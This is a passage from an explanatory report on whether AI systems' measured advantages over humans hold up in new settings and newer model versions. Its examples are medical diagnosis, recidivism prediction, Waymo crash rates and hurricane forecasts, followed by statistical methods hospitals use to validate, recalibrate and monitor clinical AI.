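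The grader ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and language models tend to rate text like their own more highly, so these figures may favour the newer model. They also can't be compared with the human ratings. Specialists had judged 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, while the grader approved 72.3% of AMIE's plans over all three visits.

AMIE's test of drug knowledge avoids this problem because pharmacists chose the correct answers. Here are the results for 300 multiple-choice questions based on the British National Formulary, a reference book on medicines.

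| | Without a drug reference | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians | 39.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.0% | 57.9% |
| AMIE, on 1.5 Flash | 44.3% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 62.2% |

Without a reference, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3 points below the physicians, while its successor scored almost 15 points above them. A conclusion from the first result that general language models know less about drugs than doctors do would have been wrong one generation later. Part of the change, though, came from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept those that 1.5 Flash got wrong without a reference and right with one, which lowered its score without a reference. A reference also helped the physicians more than it helped the newer models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead fell from 19 points to under 10 when everyone had one.

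Specialised products can fall behind in the same way. A *Nature Medicine* study from June 2026 compared three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro) with two products made for clinicians, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence. Developments Today's *General-purpose AI outscored specialized clinical tools* reports that the general models did better on 500 medical exam questions, 500 items from a test of agreement with clinicians, and 100 questions that physicians had asked during their work. For the physicians' questions, 12 clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source, and the clinical products did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search. The physicians had first asked a general-purpose model these questions, which may have favoured that kind of system. No doctors answered the questions, so the study doesn't show which products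 would beat a doctor.

The three winners have successors too. An old finding that AI trailed doctors is therefore a weak reason for a hospital to reject a current model, and a finding that an older model beat doctors doesn't cover the version now on sale. A newer version will usually be better, but this isn't guaranteed. AMIE's training improved the old model's history-taking but made its management plans worse.

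### What an upgrade leaves in place

Whether a finding still holds for newer models depends on what caused it. If a model did badly because it lacked knowledge or asked too few questions, its successor may do better. In the AMIE simulation, plain 2.5 Flash asked about family history at 95% of visits, compared with 64% for plain 1.5 Flash. A current chatbot might therefore get much more information from Bean and colleagues' participants than GPT-4o did, although people talking about themselves are less predictable than a program playing a patient. Repeating the Oxford experiment with a new model would show how much of the 60-point loss remains.

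When MIRA "examined" a patient, it received what a Boston doctor had written down after a real examination. Its score of 98.6% on appendicitis therefore depended partly on someone having pressed on the patient's abdomen. A newer model with better reasoning would still need someone to do that examination. Models that accept sound and pictures could detect a slurred voice or a rash, which neither MIRA nor AMIE could do by text, but detecting tenderness or the feel of a lump requires touch.

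Contamination may get worse with each upgrade, because newer models are usually trained on more recent text, which can include the test cases, papers about them and other people's published answers. If a newer model scores higher on the *New England Journal* cases, some of the gain may come from memory. New or unpublished cases are needed to distinguish memory from improved ability.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied both MIRA's cases and the 76 emergency patients. EconoTimes reports that patients will talk to MAI-DxO and that researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This would measure the AI's advantage with people who are ill and whose cases no model has processed. MAI-DxO can run on any language model, so the result will apply most directly to the one Microsoft chooses.

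## Comparisons outside medicine: courts, roads, storms and world events

A hospital that wants to know whether an AI still beats its doctors usually has to organise a new study. Outside medicine, some evidence of this kind already exists. Researchers have rerun a well-known courtroom comparison under different conditions, a taxi company publishes crash rates for each city, and the US government scores every hurricane forecast it issues.

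### Courts: a tie that depended on the conditions

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared it with 400 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about criminal justice. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The people were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have cited the study to argue that such tools are no more accurate than laypeople in court.

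Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the 2018 experiment and got almost the same result, but they suspected that its design had helped the humans. Its participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. About half of the defendants had reoffended, so participants who guessed "yes" half of the time were close to the actual rate. The descriptions contained only five facts, all of them relevant. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the feedback, the share of people who reoffended and the amount of information, using 645 participants and four sets of cases.

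The table shows accuracy on the two sets from Broward County.

| Prediction | Share of defendants it was true of | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest for any crime | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

COMPAS's advantage ranges from 1 point in the conditions of the original study to 29 points when violent crime is the question and people get no feedback. (For people with feedback, Lin and colleagues counted only the last ten answers, when they had had time to learn.)

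The 29-point gap is less impressive than it looks, because only 11% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so a rule that predicts "no" for everyone is also right 89% of the time. The gap arose because people predicted violence far too often. They got 40 answers in every 100 wrong, and at most 11 of those can have been missed offenders, so at least 29 were false predictions of violence. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them the true rate, but this made little difference compared with seeing one prediction after another turn out wrong.

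More information also widened the gap, but in how well people were ranked by risk rather than in accuracy. For the other two sets of cases, some participants saw ten additional risk factors, such as employment and drug use, from a second tool called the LSI-R. Accuracy hardly changed for anyone, because few of the people being judged had a risk above 50% and "no" was nearly always the best answer. The next table instead ranks them by risk. It gives the share of all reoffenders who were in the half of the group rated most dangerous, when participants had the full information and no feedback. Choosing at random would give 50%.

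| Group | People | LSI-R | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probationers, 9% sent back to prison | 58% | 74% | 80% |
| People under supervision, 29% rearrested | 57% | 62% | 66% |

With only the basic facts, people had ranked defendants about as well as the algorithms. The additional facts didn't confuse people, but they made little use of them, while the new model used them more. That model had an advantage because Lin and colleagues built it with data from the same group of people it was tested on, so the LSI-R's leads of 16 and 5 points are a better guide to what a court would get from an existing tool.

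Scientific American reports that researchers from the 2018 study contested these results. Neither experiment tested judges, which is a fair objection. But the conditions in which the algorithms did better than people are closer to a judge's, because judges rarely find out what happened to the people they released, and case files contain much more than five facts. Neither experiment included the irrelevant details found in case files, which might mislead a judge, or the occasional decisive fact that no tool takes into account.

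The 2018 result was therefore correct for its own conditions but a poor guide to others. People usually overgeneralize results in which an AI beat humans, but this result was a tie.

### Roads: the human rate varies more than the AI's

Waymo runs driverless taxis and compares their crashes with those of human drivers. Its figures to June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles in five urban areas. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over that distance. Because a lower crash rate is better, the AI's advantage is the human rate minus Waymo's.

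Waymo builds the human crash rate, or benchmark, from police records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because busy districts have more crashes per mile, it then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. This is the reweighting by case mix described earlier, applied to streets instead of patients.

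The comparison can also go wrong if it ignores unreported crashes or counts human and Waymo crashes differently. American drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the overall human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, instead of 82%. Waymo's cars usually collide with somebody else's car, so the fair measure is crashed vehicles per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Dividing human crashes by human miles would therefore make the taxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

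These are the rates of crashes with any injury, per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Between the best and worst areas, Waymo's crash rate differs by a factor of 1.7 and the human rate by a factor of 3.4. Waymo's own rate carried over from San Francisco to Los Angeles better than its lead over human drivers did. Someone who expected San Francisco's 90% reduction in Los Angeles would have predicted 0.25 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, less than a third of the real figure. Assuming San Francisco's rate of 0.67 would have been much more accurate.

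The advantage has also lasted. In an early comparison covering 7.14 million miles to October 2023, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, close to today's 82%. Waymo's own rate has since risen from 0.41 to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, but the earlier rate is based on only three crashes, and the company has moved into new areas.

#### What the road figures leave out

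Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, the newest of the five areas, and the reduction in injury crashes there is already statistically convincing. Waymo also reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but this is much weaker evidence, because human drivers would average about two over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time by luck. For all areas together, the evidence on serious injuries is strong, with about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful one.

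The figures do not cover freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, or snow, which is rare in the five areas. Waymo's lead could well be smaller on freeways, because they have no intersections and few pedestrians. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The table also leaves out dangerous driving that hits nobody. A taxi that illegally passed a stopped school bus would appear only if someone was hurt. The human benchmark leaves out such incidents too, so nobody can use them to calculate an advantage over human drivers, but they are still evidence about how safely the car drives.

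Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report even minor contact, that regulators can investigate gaps, and that it publishes its mileage and a list of crashes so that others can redo the calculation. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Waymo hides injuries, but it doesn't settle which human drivers the cars should have to outperform. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober, attentive ones. An insurance study done with Waymo does account for the age of people's cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's lead.

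A taxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure, but this probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated doesn't depend on passengers, and it was also 82% lower.

The period is a more serious problem because Waymo combines all its miles since the beginning, across many versions of its software. Its figures for March 2026 covered about 221 million miles, so the next three months supplied 19% of the June total. If the crash rate had doubled in those three months, the cumulative rate would have risen by only 19%. A city deciding whether to admit the taxis should ask for the latest quarter's figures separately, even though a single quarter contains few serious crashes.

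With those limits, this is among the best evidence that an AI's advantage over humans can hold in a new place. The advantage is for a car with human help available, since Waymo's taxis can request help from remote staff in confusing situations.

### Storms: a public score for every forecast

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for every tropical storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific every six hours, with positions and wind speeds for up to five days ahead. According to the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), staff reconstruct each storm's path after the season from all the available data and measure how far each forecast position was from it. When they compare forecasters with computer models, they use only occasions when all of them made a forecast.

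They also make sure that no model benefits from newer data. A large weather model takes hours to run, and its output may arrive after the official forecast is issued. The Center therefore shifts the model's previous run to match the storm's current position, so that the comparison uses only output that forecasters could have had at the time.

Some storms are easier to predict than others, and the Center has a way to allow for this. It runs a crude formula that knows only the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms moved, then calculates:

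skill = 100 × (error of the crude formula − error of the forecast) ÷ error of the crude formula

If the crude formula misses by 200 miles and the forecast by 60, the forecast's skill is 70%. A season of easy-to-predict storms lowers both errors, so it doesn't automatically look like better forecasting. Most medical comparisons have no equivalent way to account for easier cases.

#### Google DeepMind's two seasons

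Google DeepMind's hurricane model had its first season in 2025. In the Atlantic, it predicted storms' paths slightly more accurately than the official forecasts up to three days ahead, but not at four or five days. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate than them at two to five days, while the official forecasts were among the best at shorter range. Chance may explain some of the difference between the two oceans. The National Hurricane Center's 240 Atlantic forecasts that year covered only 13 named storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors.

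DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, showing that through September 6 DeepMind's errors across the Atlantic and the Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts at five days.

The model kept its lead in 2026 even though the season was different from the year before. The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, the highest class. In 2026, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), the Atlantic had no hurricane until October 7, while the eastern Pacific had three of Category 5 and the combined eastern and central Pacific broke the record for total storm energy. But the Center scores a five-day forecast only if the storm still exists five days later, which few weak storms do.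 The 30% probably comes in large part from Pacific storms, which the model had already forecast well at long range.

Hurricane Isaias provided a test in the Atlantic in October. Older models forecast a track towards Louisiana or Mississippi. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and came closest to the actual place, Destin in Florida. One storm proves little, a point Wallace Hogsett, then a scientist at the Center, made to KION about an earlier success. The results for the whole season to mid-October are more useful, and Lowry reports that the model was still ahead of the official track forecasts in both oceans. The Center published its full review of the 2025 season at the end of March 2026, so the final figures for 2026 are probably some months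 away.

The National Weather Service has told the public that the official forecast is more accurate across many storms than any individual model. That was a reasonable summary of earlier years, but it no longer fits the results for storm tracks.

#### What the humans still do well

The results are closer for wind speed. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official forecasts beat every model at 12 hours and four days, and roughly tied with DeepMind's at other ranges. The two were still level in September 2026. By then, the best wind forecasts came from a program that combines several models and corrects their usual errors.

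Other AI models have been much worse at this. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but had no skill at predicting wind speed, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). It badly underestimated strong storms. Its developers have since added a correction that cut the error to a third on the 2025 storms, but it still needs to be tested on new ones. As with the two mammography systems that read blurred images, a result for one AI can be badly wrong for another, even on the same storms.

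One would expect a model trained on past storms to fail most often on extreme ones. Google DeepMind (2026) says its model helped forecasters predict the sudden strengthening of Hurricane Melissa, one of the three Category 5 storms of 2025. In 2026, Hurricane Polo's central pressure fell to 892 millibars, the second-lowest on record in the eastern Pacific. These storms were rare but within the range of past ones. Neither season included a hurricane stronger than all earlier ones on record, so the model's two good years are weak evidence of how it would handle one.

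Forecasters also care about consistency. Evacuations are hard to plan when the official forecast jumps between two towns every six hours, so forecasters change their predictions gradually and accept some additional error. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a smaller average error than the official forecast, but its predictions swung back and forth at first. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error doesn't measure consistency, and a county deciding when to evacuate might reasonably prefer the forecast with the larger average error.

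Finally, the human forecasters in this comparison have seen the AI's forecast. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025, so those forecasts are made by people using AI. If forecasters trusted the model more, their forecasts would move closer to the model's and its measured lead would shrink, even though the model would be no worse. The present lead suggests that they could improve their track forecasts by following the model more closely.

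### World events: when the answer is already in the data

Language models can also predict elections, wars and prices. Their predictions on questions from past years can be scored immediately, but these questions carry the same risk of contamination as published medical cases. A model trained on text written in 2025 may have learned who won an election in 2024. If it can search the web, it may find an article from after the event, or an older page that someone has since updated.

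The effect on a score can be large. Forecasters usually measure their errors with the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a model's true score on unknown events is 0.20 and the human experts' is 0.15. If the model already knows some of the answers and predicts those perfectly, its measured score falls in proportion:

| Share of answers leaked | Model's measured score | Apparent result against experts at 0.15 |
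|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | Behind by 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.15 | Level |
| 40% | 0.12 | Ahead by 0.03 |

In this example, leaking a quarter of the answers is enough to hide the experts' whole lead. Information about later events can also leak an answer indirectly. A model trained on news that a government fell in June will make better predictions about that country's budget in May, even if its training data never mentioned the budget.

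Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably stop it from using what it learned about later events, because that knowledge remains in its weights. Researchers can use only events from after the training data ends and block later web pages. The safest method is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, because there is no answer to leak. ForecastBench, a public benchmark for language models and human forecasters, does this.

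Such a contest still has to treat both sides alike. If the experts answer on Monday and the model on Friday, the model has four more days of news. The result also depends on whether the model faces a typical expert or the average of many experts' predictions. Lin and colleagues point out that a crowd's combined judgement is often better than its average member's. A model can therefore beat most forecasters in a tournament but lose to the average of their forecasts.

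Waiting for real outcomes also changes the mix of questions. Organisers who want results within three months can't include many questions about the next decade, and a model good at predicting next month's inflation may not be good at predicting the next treaty. If they do ask about the next decade, the models they tested will be long out of date by the time the outcomes are known. A ranking from a forecasting contest is therefore most useful for short-range questions and for the model versions that took part.

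### How soon the truth arrives

| Field | Wait for the outcome | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Storms | 12 hours to 5 days | Very little, after the path has been reconstructed |
| Roads | None for a crash, but years of driving for rare kinds | Many minor crashes by human drivers |
| World events | Days to decades | The answers to long-range questions |
| Courts | One to two years | Crimes without an arrest, and what jailed people would have done |

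Storm forecasting is the only one of the four fields in which nearly all AI and human predictions can be checked within a season, so a fall in the AI's advantage would show up in that time. Predictions also don't affect a hurricane's path. In courts, jailing someone prevents anyone from observing what that person would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

When outcomes arrive quickly, accuracy is easier to measure and people can learn from their mistakes. Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and in the courtroom experiment, people who got the same kind of feedback gained 23 points of accuracy on violent crime. Judges almost never get such feedback. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record each judge's estimate of a defendant's risk and later report back what happened. They expect this to stop judges from overestimating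 risk in general, but think it would be harder to teach them which defendants are dangerous. The records would also give researchers data on human accuracy, which most studies of how models perform over time lack.

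## What can be established about a new setting

A hospital considering an AI system usually knows how accurate the system was somewhere else. It also has records of its own patients, but it doesn't know how the system would compare with its own staff on those patients. There are theoretical limits to what the hospital can infer from this information, though research on other models suggests what to expect. The hospital has to run a test to reach a firmer conclusion.

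### What source data can guarantee

The classic guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to a rule that answers yes or no and belongs to a known class of rules, such as all weighted formulas with the same nine inputs. With high probability:

error in the target ≤ error in the source + ½ × divergence + sampling allowance + λ

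The original validation study measures the error in the source. The divergence measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. Any two rules in the class will disagree on some share of the cases in each setting, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of rules. Researchers approximate it by training a classifier to predict which setting a case came from. If the classifier succeeds easily, the divergence is large. Estimating the divergence this way requires patients' records from the target but not their outcomes. The sampling allowance accounts for the fact that both sets of records are samples.

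The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in the class works well in both the source and the target. Calculating λ requires outcomes from the target.

Suppose that half of the patients at each of two hospitals have an abnormal blood test. At the source hospital, 90% of these patients develop a complication, compared with 10% of the others. A rule that predicts a complication for every patient with an abnormal test, and for no one else, is wrong for 10% of patients there. The target hospital may have the same risks, or better treatment there may have lowered the risk after an abnormal test to 50%.

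| Risks in the target | Source error | ½ × divergence | λ | Upper limit on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the source | 10% | 0 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Lower after an abnormal test | 10% | 0 | 40% | 50% | 30% |

The inputs are identical in the two rows, so the hospital cannot determine which row it is in from patient records that lack outcomes, however many it has. Unlabelled data therefore cannot rule out a concept shift.

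The table leaves out the sampling allowance. For a weighted formula with nine inputs and 10,000 records from each hospital, the allowance is 57 percentage points at 95% confidence. With a million records from each, it is still 7 points. The divergence can also be very large for images. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals from X-rays almost always identified the two hospitals it had learned from. For a class of rules that includes such a network, half the divergence is close to 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

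The bound is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter. It covers only the AI's error, so even a tight bound would leave the AI's advantage over humans unknown.

### Which assumptions allow a result to be carried over

A hospital can estimate accuracy, instead of only a worst case, if it makes two assumptions set out in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023). The first is that every kind of patient in the target also has a chance of appearing in the source. The second is that patients with the same recorded inputs have the same risk in both places. The hospital can then reweight the source results to match its own patients, as with case mix.

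The assumption about equal risks can't be tested without outcomes from the target, so Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest checking how much the error estimate depends on it. They multiply every target patient's odds of the outcome by some factor, recalculate the model's error, and use what the hospital knows about how common the outcome is to decide which factors are plausible. In the blood-test example, a factor of ¼ lowers the share of patients with complications from 50% to 36% and raises the error from 10% to about 17%. A hospital that knew its complication rate was between 36% and 50% could expect an error between 10% and about 17%.

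This check is sensible, but it can miss a change that affects only some patients. For example, when better treatment helps only patients with an abnormal test, the complication rate is 30%. Using the factor that produces this rate gives an estimated error of about 22%, but the true error is 30%.

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) analyse which assumptions are needed to apply a treatment effect found in one population to another, a question they call transportability. Their theory concerns causal effects measured in experiments, so it applies to a trial of AI-supported screening but not directly to a classifier's accuracy. They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every variable whose causes may differ between the two populations. Any unmarked variable is assumed to arise in the same way in both.

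In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures an effect in each age group, and New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then:

effect in New York = Σ (effect at each age in Los Angeles × share of that age in New York)

Suppose a treatment helps 2% of younger people and 10% of older people. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are older, the average effect there is 4.4 percentage points. If half of people in New York are older, the average effect there is 6 percentage points.

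Now suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and suppose skills tend to rise with age but have no effect on the outcome. The result needs adjusting if skills differ between the cities because New Yorkers are older, but not if the two populations are the same ages and New Yorkers learned the language earlier. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so the researchers need to know why skills differ to decide whether to adjust.

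The same problem could affect the earlier reweighting of Korean mammography results to Australian breast densities. If the X-ray machines caused part of the difference in measured density, the adjustment would be too large. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A hospital can uncover these assumptions by asking the vendor to list what must be the same at both hospitals for the published result to hold.

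### Whether the best model elsewhere is the best model here

Studies of many models provide less formal evidence. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on pairs of source and target data, such as satellite images from earlier and later years. Accuracy was often lower on the target data, but the models that were more accurate on the source data were usually more accurate on the target data too. For the satellite images, after a standard rescaling, a straight-line relationship with source accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation in target accuracy. If the same were true in medicine, a hospital could at least use published results to choose the most accurate product.

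Tissue slides from different hospitals were one of the exceptions. Among models that were right 95% of the time on the source data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Training on artificially varied images reduced this spread but didn't eliminate it.

A hospital may be able to detect such a problem without outcome data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracy in the original and new settings follows a straight line, the rate at which the models agree with one another does too, so accuracy in the new setting can be estimated from unlabelled data. For the tissue slides, agreement did not follow a line either, which would at least warn a hospital not to rely on the estimate. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting a model's performance in a new setting fail when the data contain strong shortcuts, which is when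 a hospital would most need them.

Source and target accuracy can move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this in several real datasets and pointed out that choosing a model by source accuracy then misses the one that is best on the target. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies mislabelled training data as one cause. In a test with handwritten digits whose colour models could use as a shortcut, higher source accuracy went with higher target accuracy when few labels were wrong, but with lower target accuracy when many were.

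A good average can also hide such reversals. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched standard test sets for groups of cases on which models that were more accurate in the original setting tended to be less accurate in the new one. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. According to Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

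That figure sounds worse than it is, because the method selects cases that break the trend, and a model that is the worst of many on those cases can still have a good average. But the figure does show why a hospital should look at results for particular groups of patients. For example, X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

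*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that losses in performance depended more on which two collections of X-rays were used than on the model's design. The model that did best on the NIH images had a sensitivity of 0.1% and a specificity of 99.9% on another American collection. A good ranking elsewhere is therefore a reason to test a product before its competitors, but it does not justify buying the product without testing it.

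### How much is lost depends on the task

*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests models built by AI agents, which are programs that write and test code on their own. Four of its 15 medical prediction tasks allow a comparison between a familiar setting and a new one. The table shows how much of the original score remained in the new setting, across four agents and a set of simple models. A score of 0 means the predictions are uninformative, and 1 means they are perfect.

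| Prediction | New setting | What the score measures | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of breast cancer, or death | Another group of patients | Ranking by risk | 85–100% |
| Death from breast cancer | Later diagnoses | Ranking by risk | 97–103% |
| Death in hospital after intensive care admission | New hospitals | Ranking by risk | 99–100% |
| Sepsis | A new hospital | Timely and correct alarms | 41–63% |

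The same agents, using the same methods, produced models that transferred almost perfectly on some tasks and lost about half their score on another, so it isn't safe to assume that scores will drop by a standard amount at a new hospital.

But the sepsis result may overstate how hard that task is. The original sepsis score came from patients at two hospitals, and the new one came only from the second, whose patients may be harder to predict. The later-diagnoses and intensive-care comparisons each used the same test patients for both scores. The sepsis score also depends on the decision threshold that determines when the model raises an alarm, while the other three scores measure only ranking. A threshold can stop working even when the ranking holds up, as happened with the chest X-ray models tested at Stanford.

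Adding 500 patients with known outcomes from the new hospital to the training data raised the simple model's sepsis score from 0.199 to 0.248. It also raised the score of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 0.231 to 0.299. Each regained roughly 30% of what it had lost. Another agent's score fell slightly, from 0.268 to 0.253, so a small amount of local data usually helps but isn't a reliable fix.

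### A silent trial, recalibration and a threshold

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* covers the review that put the average AUROC of Epic's sepsis model at 0.65, and reports that two other Epic tools also scored below the company's own range. An Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies looked at older versions, but agreed that such tools benefit from local validation and customisation.

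The natural first step is a silent trial, in which the system runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output, so its errors don't affect care. This tests the whole installation, including how it handles data that arrive late or not at all. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a model whose AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in its first silent trial, no better than guessing. After the developers fixed the problems, it scored 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

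A silent trial doesn't have to be large. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a London children's hospital ran a model on 1,052 admissions over six months, stored its predictions out of clinicians' sight, and compared them with how long the children stayed. Silent trials raise an ethical problem when the predictions concern something urgent, because the system may correctly predict a danger that nobody is told about. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that this complicates consent.

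The hospital should also check how many of its patients resemble those in the training data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) split the patients of five hospitals into similar and dissimilar groups. Errors were much more common in the dissimilar group at every hospital, but that group was small at two hospitals and substantial at the other three. The first two could use the model unchanged if software flagged the dissimilar patients. The other three hospitals needed to adapt it.

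If the model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are wrong, recalibration can correct them without retraining. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients in the source and 5% in the target, and nothing else differs. The odds are 0.111 in the source and 0.053 in the target, so the hospital multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.474. A predicted risk of 20% becomes 10.6%. If the predictions are also too extreme or too moderate, the hospital can fit the calibration slope and intercept described earlier to its own outcomes and use them to convert each score.

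Recalibration can make predicted risks much more accurate. In Auto-MD-bench, some agents gave rare outcomes extra weight in training, which distorts predicted risks. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 16 percentage points without recalibration and 0.8 points with it. But recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it can't help a model that ranks them badly.

Next, the hospital chooses a threshold, based on how many alerts its staff can handle and how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. It should test the threshold on patients whose data weren't used to choose it and, as the Scottish mammography service found, test it again after equipment changes.

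### How many cases a comparison needs

None of these steps shows whether the AI is more accurate than the hospital's clinicians. That comparison requires the clinicians to record their own judgement on the same cases, at the same stage, before they see the AI's answer or the outcome.

Suppose 400 patients take part. In 320 cases, the AI and the clinician are both right or both wrong. In the other 80, only one of them is right, the AI in 50 and the clinician in 30. The AI advantage is (50 − 30) ÷ 400, or 5 percentage points. If D is the share of cases in which only one is right, d is the advantage and n is the number of cases, then:

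95% interval = d ± 1.96 × √[(D − d²) ÷ n]

With D = 0.20, d = 0.05 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. The hospital can be fairly confident that the AI is ahead, but it can't tell whether the lead is trivial or large. It would need about 1,900 cases to measure the lead to within 2 points either way.

Testing the AI and clinicians on the same cases can give a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy. If the AI got 85% right on 400 patients and clinicians got 80% right on 400 different ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.3 to 10.3 points, despite using twice as many patients as a test of both on the same 400.

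A hospital planning such a study should also allow for chance variation in its sample. If the AI's true lead were 5 points, a study of 400 cases would have only about a 61% chance of producing an interval entirely above zero. About 620 cases would raise that chance to 80%.

These numbers include only cases that count towards the metric. To compare sensitivity for sepsis, the study needs 400 patients with sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where sepsis occurred in 1.8% of encounters, it would need more than 22,000 encounters to find that many.

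### What a randomised trial adds

A silent comparison can't show whether patients benefit. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, points out that benefit also depends on whether the AI improves decisions without causing new harms, such as too many alerts. A randomised trial measures this directly. It assigns access to the AI at random among patients or clinicians, so any difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from that access. Such trials are still uncommon. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations in which fewer than 10% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had support from prospective clinical trials.

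Randomisation makes the two groups in a trial comparable with each other, but not with patients at another hospital. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, task, organisation and AI version. It also lists ways a trial of AI can go wrong even in its own setting, such as the vendor updating the model halfway through or people in the control group using a chatbot on their own.

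Not every hospital needs its own trial. For example, a clinic whose screening programme resembles Sweden's could rely on the Swedish mammography trial once a silent trial had confirmed that the software works on the clinic's machines.

### Monitoring, updates and retirement

Once the AI is in use, the hospital has to find out whether its accuracy changes. Missing inputs and the number of alerts can give an early warning, and the model's confidence is also useful. In the two Hanoi hospitals studied by Chapagai and colleagues, 57% of one model's positive findings were false. Among the half in which the model was most confident, 42% were false. Confidence can help staff decide which findings to check first, but it's far too weak a signal to replace checking.

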